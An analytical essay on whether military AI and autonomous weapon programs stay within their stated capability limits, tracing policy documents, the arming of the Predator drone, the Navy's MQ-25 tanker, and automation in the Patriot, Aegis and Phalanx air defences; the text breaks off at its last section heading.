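# Whether Military AI Programs Stay Within Their Intended Capability Limits

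## What a capability limit is and where it is written down

Armed forces buy AI software to do work that people used to do by eye or by judgement, such as finding vehicles in drone video, steering an aircraft, or deciding which incoming missile to shoot at first. Officials and suppliers often state in advance that such a system will only label video, for instance, or will never fire without a person's decision. These statements set capability limits, which are boundaries on what a system may do, against which targets, where, or with how little human involvement. Whether a program stays within its limits depends partly on the machine but also, to a surprising degree, on which documents the limits are written in, because some documents are much easier to change than others.

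In a mid-2026 statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an unnamed US defence official said that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons and the source of the standard American definitions, contains no such rule. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing from Congress's research arm, the Congressional Research Service, such judgement need not involve manual control of the weapon, and US policy does not prohibit weapons that select and attack targets on their own. The official therefore described a stricter limit than the policy sets, and another official could drop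 it in a later statement.

### Five places to write a limit

Limits on American systems appear in requirements documents, department policy, statutes, contracts, suppliers' usage policies and public statements.

A requirements document officially lists what a new system must do, such as how far it must fly, what it must carry, what its sensors must detect, and sometimes which tasks must stay with a person. The service that wants the system, such as the Army or Navy, writes the document. The Department of War's 2025 memo *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* began abolishing the old joint approval process, and in most cases the service can now approve its own changes too. (Department of War has been a secondary name for the Department of Defense since September 2025.) The services must share approved requirements with the Joint Staff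 and two Pentagon offices. The memo does not require them to tell the public, and many requirements documents never become public.

The next level up is department policy, set out in Directive 3000.09. The deputy secretary of defence signed the current version in January 2023, and DefenseScoop (2023) described it as the first major update since 2012. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the secretary 90 days to issue the next update and ordered a review every year after that. By law, the secretary must notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive, describing it and giving the reasons, so the committees may learn of a change after it takes effect. The memorandum also calls for a classified annex, whose contents outsiders will not be able to compare with anything.

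Only Congress can amend a statute, normally with the president's signature, and for military matters it usually does so through the annual defence authorisation act. The act for fiscal year 2026 was the 65th in as many years, and eight of the last ten became law in December, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Senate subcommittees began work on that act on 8 July 2025, the House passed its version by 231 votes to 196 on 10 September, and the act became law in December. A statutory limit therefore changes slowly, and the votes that change it are on record. The drafting is harder to follow because six of the seven Senate subcommittees met in closed session, as did the full committee when it approved the bill by 26 to 1 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

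The same wording can appear in more than one of these places. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported new steps in the Senate. According to NOTUS, the Senate's defence bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive uses the same phrase, and the bill leaves it just as vague. Enactment would still matter, because a deputy secretary who can reissue a directive cannot repeal a law.

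Both parties must agree to amend a contract, whereas a supplier can revise its own usage policy alone at any time. Suppliers usually publish their usage policies, but the terms of a particular military contract are harder to see. The buyer also has power. The White House memorandum instructs agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system on which their missions depend, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against that policy. These instructions responded to a dispute with the AI company Anthropic over military use of its model Claude, as Freedberg (2026) reported in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, drawing on interviews with former Pentagon officials. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year, but must report each one to two presidential advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not provide for wider notice.

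Public statements are the easiest limits to change. A spokesperson or a company's sales staff can alter one at any time, without notice and usually without legal consequence. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that contractors will often describe their products in whatever terms win contracts. The Turkish company STM, for example, says that a human operator carries out the strikes of its Kargu-2 drone. A 2021 United Nations report described the drone's use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had acted autonomously, which STM disputes. A statement like STM's is still useful because it gives outsiders a specific claim to check.

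### Three kinds of growth

It is better to distinguish requirements growth, autonomy expansion and mission creep, although "mission creep" is a common label for any military program that ends up larger than its sponsors promised. Requirements growth is a change to a program's official requirements that adds functions or performance after development has begun. Autonomy expansion is the transfer of a step in finding, choosing or attacking a target from a person to the machine. Mission creep, in the narrow sense, is the use of a system for purposes or in places that officials did not approve, whether or not anyone alters the equipment.

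Suppose an army commissions an unarmed drone to watch for trucks along forty kilometres of its own border. A pilot will fly it, and an analyst will search the video. Two years into development, the army amends the requirements so the drone must stay up for twenty hours instead of ten and carry a night camera. This is only requirements growth, because the pilot and the analyst will still do the same jobs along the same border.

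Suppose instead that the requirements stay the same but the supplier sends a software update. The new software searches the video itself and shows the analyst only the moments when it has found a truck. This is autonomy expansion, because a step in finding targets has passed from a person to the machine. The requirements document called for "detection of trucks" without specifying who or what would do the detecting, so it did not have to change.

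Mission creep is using the drone for a new purpose without changing the aircraft or its software, so an engineer who inspected it afterwards would find no difference. For example, a commander might send the drone thirty kilometres into the neighbouring country to find gun positions for the artillery.

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers some changes of all these types, but only for certain weapons. It requires a senior review, meaning approval by top Pentagon officials before development and again before fielding, for autonomous weapons outside a few exempt classes. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that it falls outside the original approval. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so the invented border drone could go through all three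 changes without a senior review.

### What the person does

The American definitions depend mainly on the operator's role in an attack rather than on how sophisticated the technology is. In a semi-autonomous weapon, the operator selects the target, but the machine may find and track possible targets, draw the operator's attention to them, rank the ones already selected, time the shot and steer the missile in its last seconds. A missile that homes in by itself after launch can therefore count as semi-autonomous.

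The operator may also select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. Under the Department of Defense definition, a general class, such as every tank of one model, does not qualify. Just Security describes a case that is harder to classify. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that its reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The definition does not settle whether the drones may now hunt for the tanks one by one, and an officer could defend either reading.

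An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets while a person watches and can stop it. The directive's definition calls for the ability to intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but the operator can do little to prevent that damage if the engagement ends before they understand it.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This definition includes supervised weapons, though describing humans as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop tends to obscure that. Such weapons are not new. Israel's Harpy drone, which could detect and attack radar emitters by itself from the early 1990s, arguably fits the definition.

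A machine's abilities and its permissions can differ, which makes a limit harder to check. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator "on the loop", which suggests supervision, but its chief executive explained in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision to engage or abort. Just Security concludes that a potentially autonomous weapon is reportedly operating as a semi-autonomous one, partly by design and partly by standard procedure. A commander can remove a limit with an order if it rests on procedure alone.

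Decision-support systems fall outside all of these weapon classes. They analyse data and recommend targets or actions but do not release weapons. A person still makes the selection, at least formally. No definition can settle the factual question of how much that person actually decides when software has prepared the list and they have a minute for each name on it.

### How to read procurement records

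Much of the public evidence about military systems comes from procurement records, and each type can be used to answer only a fairly narrow question.

A requirements document shows what the buyer asked for. If successive versions survive, they also show when the buyer began asking for more. The document is poor evidence of what the supplier delivered and no evidence of how crews use the system.

The military services use budget justifications to ask Congress for money, and these documents often describe the coming year's work in some detail. They are easiest to follow for a program of record, which has its own continuing line in the defence budget. Congress decides what to authorise and then what to appropriate, in separate legislation, so the amounts requested, authorised and appropriated can differ. The Congressional Research Service reports that, for fiscal year 2026, Congress disagreed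 with the Navy's plan for funding additional destroyers and a submarine and provided more discretionary money for them than the administration had requested. A line about "automatic target recognition" in a justification is therefore good evidence that a service wanted the function, but it does not establish that Congress paid for it, let alone that it worked.

Contract notices typically name the supplier, a sum and the general nature of the work. The sum may be a contract ceiling, which is the most the government is allowed to spend under the contract, but people often misread it as a measure of capability. When a ceiling triples, the government may be buying the same software for three times as many users, for more years, or with more computing power. A larger ceiling means the government may spend more, but it does not prove that the software has more autonomy. Autonomy can also increase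 without extra spending, since a software update under an existing contract can hand a task from a person to a machine.

Test reports come closest to showing what a machine can do. The directive calls for further tests when a weapon changes after its initial operational testing, and the Pentagon's test director can order them for each new "operating state", so successive reports may reveal a function that earlier versions lacked. Each report covers only the version tested, in the conditions the testers arranged, and parts of it may be secret. It cannot show how a unit later used the system. Auditors can sometimes fill that gap because they may see orders, logs and internal approvals that outsiders cannot. But they work after the event and only on programs that they or their sponsors choose, so the absence of a critical audit is weak evidence that a program stayed within its limits.

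A commander can relax a procedure without changing any of these records. The useful evidence about procedural limits is therefore in records of how a system was used, such as investigations, court papers, interviews with operators and sometimes leaks.

### Four outcomes

A stated limit can have one of four outcomes. It held if the system stayed within it for as long as the records run. It was revised openly if the people with authority to change it did so in a text or a vote that outsiders could read. For example, the Department of Defense's 2012 version of the directive allowed supervised weapons to defend crewed bases and platforms without senior review, and the 2023 version added the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Anyone comparing the two texts could see that the exemption had grown. An open revision is not necessarily a wise one. Some changes of wording don't change a limit.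 Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the newer version deletes the word "human" before "operator" in its definition of an autonomous weapon, but the glossary defines an operator as a person.

A limit was exceeded without open revision if the system's functions or use went beyond it while the public version of the limit did not change. A secret amendment also falls in this category once it becomes known, even if the officials who made it were fully authorized to do so.

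In the remaining cases, which are common, public records don't show whether a program has stayed within its limits. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon under the directive. Human Rights Watch had asked for transparent reviews earlier that year. Congress now requires annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, but those go to the defence committees. The 2026 memorandum places accountability for AI in the chain of command instead of with an external regulator, as the Council on Foreign Relations observes, so no outside regulator has files that could later show whether a program complied. Assessments of such programs should say that compliance cannot be checked, without implying either suspicion or reassurance.

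The publicly known cases are a skewed sample. Reporters, litigants and legislators take an interest when a limit is broken, but not when a drone films roads for ten years and does nothing else. Limits that held therefore leave little trace, and the verdict "held" often rests on an absence of contrary evidence, which is weaker than a record of compliance. Classified programs are missing altogether, and outsiders can't know whether they have had more breaches than the public ones or have tighter internal controls. American cases are over-represented because the United States publishes more about its weapons than other countries do, and a country that publishes little will seem to have broken few promises. The share of broken limits among known cases is therefore not an estimate of how often limits break. The cases are better evidence of how particular limits failed or held, and of who was in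 a position to notice.

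## The Predator and the carrier drone: requirements that grew and requirements that shrank

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, surveyed 46 American weapon programs for its 2008 report *Assessments of Selected Weapon Programs* and found that 63 percent had changed their requirements after development began. Research and development costs in those programs had grown 72 percent beyond the first estimates, compared with 11 percent in programs whose requirements had not changed.

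The auditors took the gap as an argument for settling requirements early, and it probably is one, but the numbers are less reliable than they look. The 72 percent average leaves out the C-130J transport aircraft because of its extreme cost growth, and including it raises the average to 210 percent. Cost growth may also be a cause of changed requirements, not only a result. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), a June report on waste, describes programs that respond to rising costs by buying fewer units and "scaling back promised capabilities".

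By 2026 GAO was also worried about requirements that change too little. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), which covers 104 of the Pentagon's most expensive programs, lists "overly prescriptive requirements" among the persistent causes of delay. Major programs now expect to take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first capability, long enough for the original need to go out of date. GAO wants programs to begin with a small set of essential functions and revise it with the people who will use the weapon. A program that did this would change its requirements often and on purpose, and a survey like the one in 2008 would count it as unstable.

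These figures do not measure autonomy. GAO counted additions, reductions and deferments alike, so a longer range, a cancelled radio and a postponed radar would all qualify. Autonomy can also grow while the requirements stay the same, as in the example of the border drone. Roughly half the programs that gave GAO software data in 2008 expected at least 25 percent more code than they had at the start, but the extra code might run a radio or a fuel gauge rather than add autonomy. One has to follow individual programs to find out whether a person's job changed.

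### A drone built to watch

General Atomics, a privately held Californian company, first flew the Predator on 3 July 1994 under a Pentagon demonstration program meant to produce new technology quickly. It was a slow propeller drone, lighter than an economy car, with daylight and infrared cameras under its nose. The Navy ran the demonstration and a Pentagon reconnaissance office paid for it. Whittle reconstructs what came next in *Predator's Big Safari* (2011), using interviews and internal Air Force papers. His publisher belongs to the Air Force Association and his tone is admiring, but he is unusually precise about who approved what.

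By 1995 the Predator was flying over Bosnia in what Air & Space Forces Magazine calls a reconnaissance role. Whittle does not name the official who approved that deployment. In April 1996 Defense Secretary William Perry made the Air Force responsible for operating the aircraft, and in 1998, after Congress ordered the Pentagon to return drone programs to the services, the Air Force took over the rest of the program. According to Air & Space Magazine's *Hellfire Meets Predator*, Congress had responded to a 1987 arms treaty by giving the Navy-run drone office authority only over "nonlethal" drones. Because that limit applied to the office, it probably no longer covered the Predator after the transfer.

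Thomas Cassidy, the company's president, had thought of arming the Predator from the earliest days, and its wings already had attachment points for payloads that might include weapons. In 1996 the House of Representatives passed a provision authorising $10 million to test guided weapons on a Predator or a similar drone. The Pentagon objected, and House and Senate negotiators dropped it. The Predator remained a surveillance aircraft largely because officials preferred it that way.

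The Kosovo war of 1999 changed their minds. NATO kept most of its aircraft above 15,000 feet, out of reach of Serb missiles, while Predators flew below the clouds and found vehicles that the pilots could not see. Controllers in Italy watched the video and tried to guide the pilots to the targets by radio, which was nearly impossible. On 14 April the Air Force's acquisition office ordered engineers to spend no more than three weeks giving the Predator a laser designator, a device that marks a target so that another aircraft can bomb it. General John Jumper, who then commanded US air forces in Europe, had suggested the designator to the Air Force chief of staff, General Michael Ryan.

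The job went to Big Safari, an Air Force office largely exempt from the usual requirements studies and test stages. It obtained laser turrets that the Navy had bought for helicopters, and two modified Predators reached Bosnia in late May. On 2 June a sensor operator followed a Serb military vehicle to a garage or barn and marked the building, which an A-10 attack aircraft then bombed. Serbia agreed to peace terms the next day.

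When the drones came home, Air Combat Command removed their turrets and put them in storage because a laser designator was not an official Predator requirement. For once, a requirements document had limited what the drone could do, but not for long. Jumper, who had since taken charge of that command, was furious when he found out in early 2000. On 1 May his headquarters told the rest of the Air Force that the idea of the Predator as just a reconnaissance aircraft "no longer applies", and that weapons would be the next step.

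### Whether an armed drone was a cruise missile

On 21 June 2000 Jumper chose the Hellfire, a laser-guided missile weighing about 100 pounds that Army helicopters carried. The Army had thousands in stock, whereas the two Air Force alternatives were years from production. In July he promised Big Safari $3 million, and Ryan was to find the money. Congressional leaders had to approve a "new start" because no earlier budget justification had mentioned arming the Predator, and they did so in September. The Pentagon also had to decide whether an armed Predator would be legal.

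The difficulty was the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union. It banned all land-based ballistic and cruise missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The treaty defined a cruise missile as any unmanned, self-propelled vehicle that relied on aerodynamic lift for most of its flight, and the ban applied to those that flew from the ground and delivered weapons.

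The Predator is an unmanned aircraft that takes off from a runway and flies on wings. Its range also fell within the prohibited band, as Lopez noted in the trade magazine Flight International in November 2000. With a Hellfire missile under each wing, it would also deliver weapons. The definition did not include the common-sense distinction that a cruise missile destroys itself on its target, while a Predator fires its weapons and flies home.

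The engineers avoided building a complete armed aircraft before they had a ruling. They took the wings off a Predator, propped them on sawhorses, and ran wires from a test missile on one wing to the computer in the fuselage. By 17 October they had done all they could, and the flight tests planned for November did not happen. On 22 December Big Safari got permission to continue, because the Pentagon's Compliance Review Group had decided that an armed Predator was not a ground-launched cruise missile. Flight International also reported that department lawyers saw no breach and that senior officials had let the tests proceed.

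The reasoning is less well documented. *Intermediate-range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, an article on the hobbyist site Aerospaceweb and a weaker source than the others, reports that the State Department objected at first. A board of Defense and State officials then reportedly decided that the term "weapon-delivery vehicle" was specific enough to exclude armed drones. This is odd, since an armed Predator delivers weapons, but the board may have taken the term to mean a vehicle that carries its warhead into the target. The board reportedly warned that armed drones might still count as cruise missiles in future.

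The ruling settled the question only within the American government. Russia's Foreign Ministry later complained that American armed drones fell under the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Still Violating INF Treaty, U.S. Says*. Jon Wolfsthal of the US National Security Council had already rejected that argument, saying that drones are not cruise missiles, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 19 No. 13*. In 2019 the United States left the treaty over a Russian missile, as Bugos (2019) describes in *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns*, and the dispute no longer mattered in practice.

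### From the first shot to the Reaper

Big Safari fired its first Hellfire on 23 January 2001 from a Predator chained to a concrete pad on a Californian mountaintop, mainly to see how the launch would affect the aircraft. The team first fired in flight on 16 February, using an inert missile, and General Atomics announced the success in a news release. Five days later the team fired a live missile. The Air Force's acquisition office approved a second phase in March, and by the end of May the crews were firing from 15,000 feet.

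The CIA, which was looking for a way to kill Osama bin Laden, paid for a separate series of shots at an adobe building like his residence in Afghanistan. The Hellfire, designed to penetrate tanks, went through the wall and buried itself in the ground, where it was unlikely to kill anyone not very close.

Senior officials had to approve the weapon's use. On 11 July Stephen Hadley, the deputy national security adviser, directed the Pentagon and the CIA to have armed Predators ready by 1 September. On 4 September, a week before the 11 September attacks, the president's senior advisers agreed to send only unarmed ones for the time being, while policymakers still disagreed about whether the CIA could legally use an armed one. On 7 October, the first night of the Afghan war, General Tommy Franks, the campaign's commander, ordered the first strike. The crew had followed the Taliban leader Mullah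 Omar to a compound and fired from a control station in the parking lot of CIA headquarters in Virginia. The missile destroyed a vehicle and killed a couple of men, apparently Omar's bodyguards.

On 12 December Jumper, by now the Air Force chief of staff, approved an official requirement to fit Hellfires to every Predator, nine weeks after one had fired in combat. Congress provided $167.6 million to add sensors and missiles to the fleet and buy four more aircraft. In 2002 the Air Force changed the drone's designation from RQ-1 to MQ-1, replacing the R for reconnaissance with an M for multi-role.

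Testing was further behind. In February 2002, when the armed Predator had already been in combat for four months, the Pentagon's test director published a finding that the Predator was "not operationally effective or suitable". The finding was based on trials of the unarmed version in October 2000, so it could not show how well the armed one worked.

Once the Predator had proved useful, it quickly gained other functions. Big Safari gave gunship crews, and then soldiers on the ground, a direct view of its video. In late 2002, after Iraqi fighters began attacking Predators over Iraq, Big Safari fitted some of the drones with Stinger anti-aircraft missiles. On 23 December, one exchanged missiles with an Iraqi MiG-25 and was shot down. Predators were also used in more places, and SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, records armed Predator attacks on al-Qaeda targets in Yemen as well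 as Afghanistan.

The Air Force also bought a larger derivative that could carry bombs as well as Hellfires, and later named it the MQ-9 Reaper. The service bought it as an armed system from the start, as it now plans to do with newer uncrewed combat aircraft. Germany, by contrast, put the question of arming its drones to parliament.

A person made the decision to fire throughout these changes. According to the U.S. Air Force, a pilot controls the Predator and commands the mission while a second crew member operates the sensors and weapons. The Hellfire homes in on a laser spot that the crew chooses where to place. Flying the aircraft from Virginia instead of a nearby base moved the crew several thousand miles but did not automate any part of the decision. In the terms of the first section, arming the Predator was requirements growth, not autonomy expansion. In a planning document released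 in 2009, however, the Air Force predicted that by 2047 it would have drones able to decide on their own whether to attack.

### The carrier drone that became a tanker

The Navy's carrier drone lost a function instead of gaining one. The Navy had planned an aircraft called Unmanned Carrier-Launched Airborne Surveillance and Strike, which would watch large areas and attack targets. The Navy leaned towards an affordable aircraft with long endurance and a modest weapon load, but critics in Congress wanted a stealthy one that could attack well-defended targets from far away, because they expected enemy missiles to keep carriers too far away for their fighters to reach those targets.

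It was hard to get both long endurance and stealth on one budget. A drone needs long wings and a fuel-efficient engine to stay up for most of a day, while a drone built to get past modern radar needs a carefully shaped body with room for its weapons inside and costs much more. The argument delayed the competition to build the aircraft while the Pentagon reviewed its requirements.

In 2016 the Navy chose neither version. Its budget plan turned the project into a refuelling aircraft, later named the MQ-25 Stingray, with surveillance as a secondary job and no strike role. A tanker was expected to be cheaper and less risky. It also met an immediate need, since the Navy was using some of its fighters to refuel others, which wore them out and kept them from other work. Supporters of a long-range strike drone could fairly object that the tanker did not solve the problem of well-defended targets,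 because it extended the reach of crewed fighters but pilots would still have to fly the dangerous part.

Although the program dropped the strike role, GAO's 2026 assessment reports a delay of two and a half years to the aircraft's entry into service. Officials attribute the delay to trouble building the first test units and qualifying parts. The first production-representative aircraft flew on 25 April 2026. It can taxi, take off, fly and land autonomously, according to The Aviationist's *Boeing Releases Images of First Operational MQ-25’s Maiden Flight* (2026), although pilots from Boeing and the Navy controlled that flight from a ground station. In May the Navy approved limited production. The plan is for three aircraft, with options for eight more, according to *Navy’s MQ-25A Stingray Secures Milestone C Approval*, a notice from DVIDS, the US military's media service. The first three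 are due before development testing ends in early 2028, and GAO warns that faults found in those tests could require expensive changes.

The MQ-25 and the Predator show that a drone's autonomy and its weapons need not increase together. The MQ-25, a tanker, can handle its own take-offs and landings but has no weapons, while the Predator had a pilot at the controls and killed people. The tanker is still relevant to attacks. Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao described it as increasing the "lethality" of carrier groups, and GAO notes that the Navy still expects it to identify and report surface targets. The Navy could automate much of that work without adding a weapon.

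The Navy might also expand the missions of the Orca, an undersea drone about the size of a railway carriage. It began developing the Orca to lay mines and is now evaluating payloads for other missions. GAO also found that the Navy had no licences for data rights to the Orca's software, could not inspect it and depended on Boeing to change it. Navy officials plan to buy more of those rights. Until they do, the Navy would struggle to check any limit that depended on the software.

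### Which limits moved

The Predator's surveillance-only role was revised openly, if untidily. Congressional leaders approved the new start, the trade press covered the treaty problem, and the manufacturer announced the first missile launch in flight, all before the armed aircraft went to war. The public learned of the armed Predator's use in combat only some weeks after the first strike. The Kosovo laser is harder to classify because requirements documents do not normally forbid extras. If the requirement counts as a limit, as Air Combat Command treated it, the wartime Predators exceeded it without open revision, and the command restored it afterwards.

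According to public records, people continued to decide when to fire, as the rule required. Those records cannot show whether the CIA stayed within its limits on where it could use armed Predators, and against whom, because officials set those limits largely in secret. Compliance with the treaty cannot be determined either, because the two governments interpreted it differently and nobody with authority over both ever ruled on its meaning. The Navy removed the carrier drone's strike role openly, in a published budget plan.

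## Automated air defence: Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot

Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can select targets automatically, had been on warships for about twenty years when the Predator, whose crew chose every target, first fired a missile in 2001. The US Navy developed Phalanx after Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with low-flying missiles in 1967. Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, and Patriot, the Army's long-range air-defence missile, also have automatic modes. In those modes, all three are operator-supervised autonomous weapons, and armed forces accepted them long before modern AI.

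### Why armed forces accepted automatic fire

Air defences were automated mainly for speed. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers a kilometre in about three seconds. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air-defence systems, reports that several short-range systems can go from detecting a target to firing in about six seconds. An operator who had to study the radar contact, recall the rules and press a button could easily take longer.

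Automatic fire was also easier to accept because Phalanx was meant to shoot at missiles, a warship at sea usually has few civilians near it, and an operator can stop the gun. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on fully autonomous weapons, relied on similar points in 2020 when it wrote that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome "seem to function within the bounds of meaningful human control". The Pentagon does not require senior review for supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases.

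Apart from speed and the ability to stop the weapon, these conditions depend on where the weapon is and what else is in the sky, so the same equipment may meet them in one place but not another.

### Where the person acts

An engagement begins when the radar detects an object and the computer works out its path and speed. The computer compares the path with the zones where the weapon may fire. Some systems also send a coded radio query, called identification friend or foe (IFF), which friendly aircraft should answer automatically. The operators consult their rules of engagement, the computer ranks the threats if there are several, and a launcher or gun fires.

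In manual mode, an operator authorises each launch. In automatic mode, the operator switches the system on and can then only watch it or stop it.

Patriot has two modes, semi-automatic and automatic, which Hawley describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017), drawing on more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist working on Army air defence. In both modes, the system detects and classifies the object, and the crew is supposed to add information from other sources. In semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The crew can also abort a missile in flight. Flipping a switch can therefore change Patriot from a semi-autonomous weapon into a supervised autonomous one.

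Bode and Watts also quote a description of the automatic mode, according to which a person still makes the final launch decision. Hawley's account contradicts that description, and he is the better authority.

Public descriptions of Aegis are less exact. Aegis combines radar, command and weapons, and its current radar can reportedly track more than a hundred targets at once. The crew normally decides whether to fire, but according to Bode and Watts, the system can run automatically in certain circumstances. It gained a ballistic-missile defence role in 2005, which probably required more automation.

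Official statements can fail to distinguish between authorising a shot and switching on an automatic mode. In 2014 Lord Astor of Hever, answering for the British Ministry of Defence, told Parliament that a person authorised every weapon release, even with Phalanx. Yet the ministry's doctrine describes an automatic mode in which Phalanx can destroy incoming rockets "within very limited parameters". The two statements are consistent only if switching on that mode counts as authorising every shot that follows.

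### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried the Aegis system, shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its crew mistook the climbing Airbus for a descending F-14 fighter, and the captain had about four minutes between the first radar contact and the decision to fire. The Navy had loosened its rules of engagement the year before, after Iraqi missiles killed 37 sailors on the USS Stark.

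The captain made that decision, so the case is evidence about people under pressure rather than about an autonomous mode. The Pentagon's investigation found that Aegis had worked as designed, and its displays showed the aircraft climbing. A nearby frigate without Aegis, the USS Sides, had the same radar data, and its captain held fire because the plane was not behaving like a combat aircraft.

Human control over firing did not prevent the mistake, and Aegis contributed to it. The system had automatically changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to a Navy jet landing on a carrier, and nobody had told the captain.

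### How Patriot's automatic mode came into use

When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it advised crews not to use the automatic mode. Engineers had adapted that mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and mistakes are more likely. Early studies involving Hawley suggested that Patriot's software could not reliably handle ambiguous cases. The Army kept the mode anyway because it was already available and might be useful in a major war with the Soviet Union.

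Starting in 1988, the Army upgraded Patriot to engage short-range ballistic missiles. These engagements are too fast and complicated for a person to direct each step, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. According to official statistics, Patriot destroyed 79 percent of the Scuds fired at Saudi Arabia and 40 percent of those fired at Israel. Bode and Watts report that a congressional inquiry later put the overall figure below 9 percent.

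According to Hawley, the Army left that war with too much faith in the automatic mode. He wrote a paper in 1992 about the known dangers of supervising automated systems, but could not persuade the people who developed Patriot and its training. The Army then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing on the result, which said that after twelve years of training mainly against ballistic missiles, some of the operators' skills in keeping track of aircraft had "atrophied".

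This was autonomy expansion. The software upgrades mattered, but commanders handed the decision to fire to the machine when they began using a mode that Patriot had included from the start.

### The friendly-fire incidents of 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was assigned to stop ballistic missiles. It could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars, but it had no assigned role against aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the secretary of defence, found that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, with eight successes and one probable success. Patriot units also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

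The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. FlightGlobal dates the loss to 22 March, but Bode and Watts give 24 March. A Patriot battery classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, got no answer to its IFF query and fired under its self-defence rules, killing both of the jet's crew. The British accident summary states that "the Patriot crew launched the missile", so the shot may not have been fully automatic. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* concludes that automation and its speed were probably enough to cause the accident, though other systems might have prevented it. The Cove, an Australian Army website, finds no single cause.

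Automation's role is clearer in the loss of a US Navy F-18 and its pilot on 2 April. After the Tornado loss, Patriot units had begun keeping their launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but because the batteries under him were in automatic mode, the order launched a missile. Hawley explains that the interceptor's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile, found none and locked onto the F-18.

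The tactical director could have stopped the missile, but he first had to realise that his order had launched one. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the shot. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

Between these two losses, on 25 March, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it, but according to the U.S. Army nobody was hurt.

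The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls behind the incidents, but warned that the data were often too limited to establish exact causes. The IFF equipment performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot, Aegis and the radar aircraft shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and operators were trained to trust the software. That protocol suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq Patriot had only nine enemy missiles to engage, while allied aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

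Even if the software had mistaken only one in 10,000 of the 41,000 sorties for a missile, it would have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of its alarms would have been wrong. The real error rate is unknown, and with 60 Patriot units watching, each sortie could give several chances for a mistake. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18 percent of Patriot's engagements, or two in eleven, and called the rate unacceptable. The two losses are a tiny fraction of all sorties, but the share of engagements is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust the next alarm.

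The board recommended more operator control. After the F-18 was shot down, the Air Force had already forbidden Patriot units to fire without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this in effect removed Patriot from combat, because a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to request authorisation. By luck, no more Iraqi missiles came.

The Army also changed the command process and taught trainees to question the machine's classifications. But by 2017 it had not lengthened training substantially, and similar incidents still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

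### Phalanx moves ashore

By 2017, the makers of Phalanx had produced more than 850 systems for over twenty states. Phalanx was also in use on land, where it can protect bases from rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. These targets are still objects rather than people, but they leave operators even less time to deliberate. A land base may also have civilians nearby and friendly aircraft landing inside the fence, so safe use depends more on setting the weapon's firing zones correctly.

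Phalanx can also engage small surface craft. These boats usually have people in them, so firing on them automatically would lose one of its original justifications, that the targets are unmanned.

Drones are now driving the development of air defences in general. Some existing systems are poorly suited to small, slow targets, and media reports described Russian-made Pantsir systems performing poorly against them in Libya. An operator facing a single slow drone may have time to think, so the case for automatic fire is weaker than it is against a large group arriving together.

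### Whether supervision became a formality

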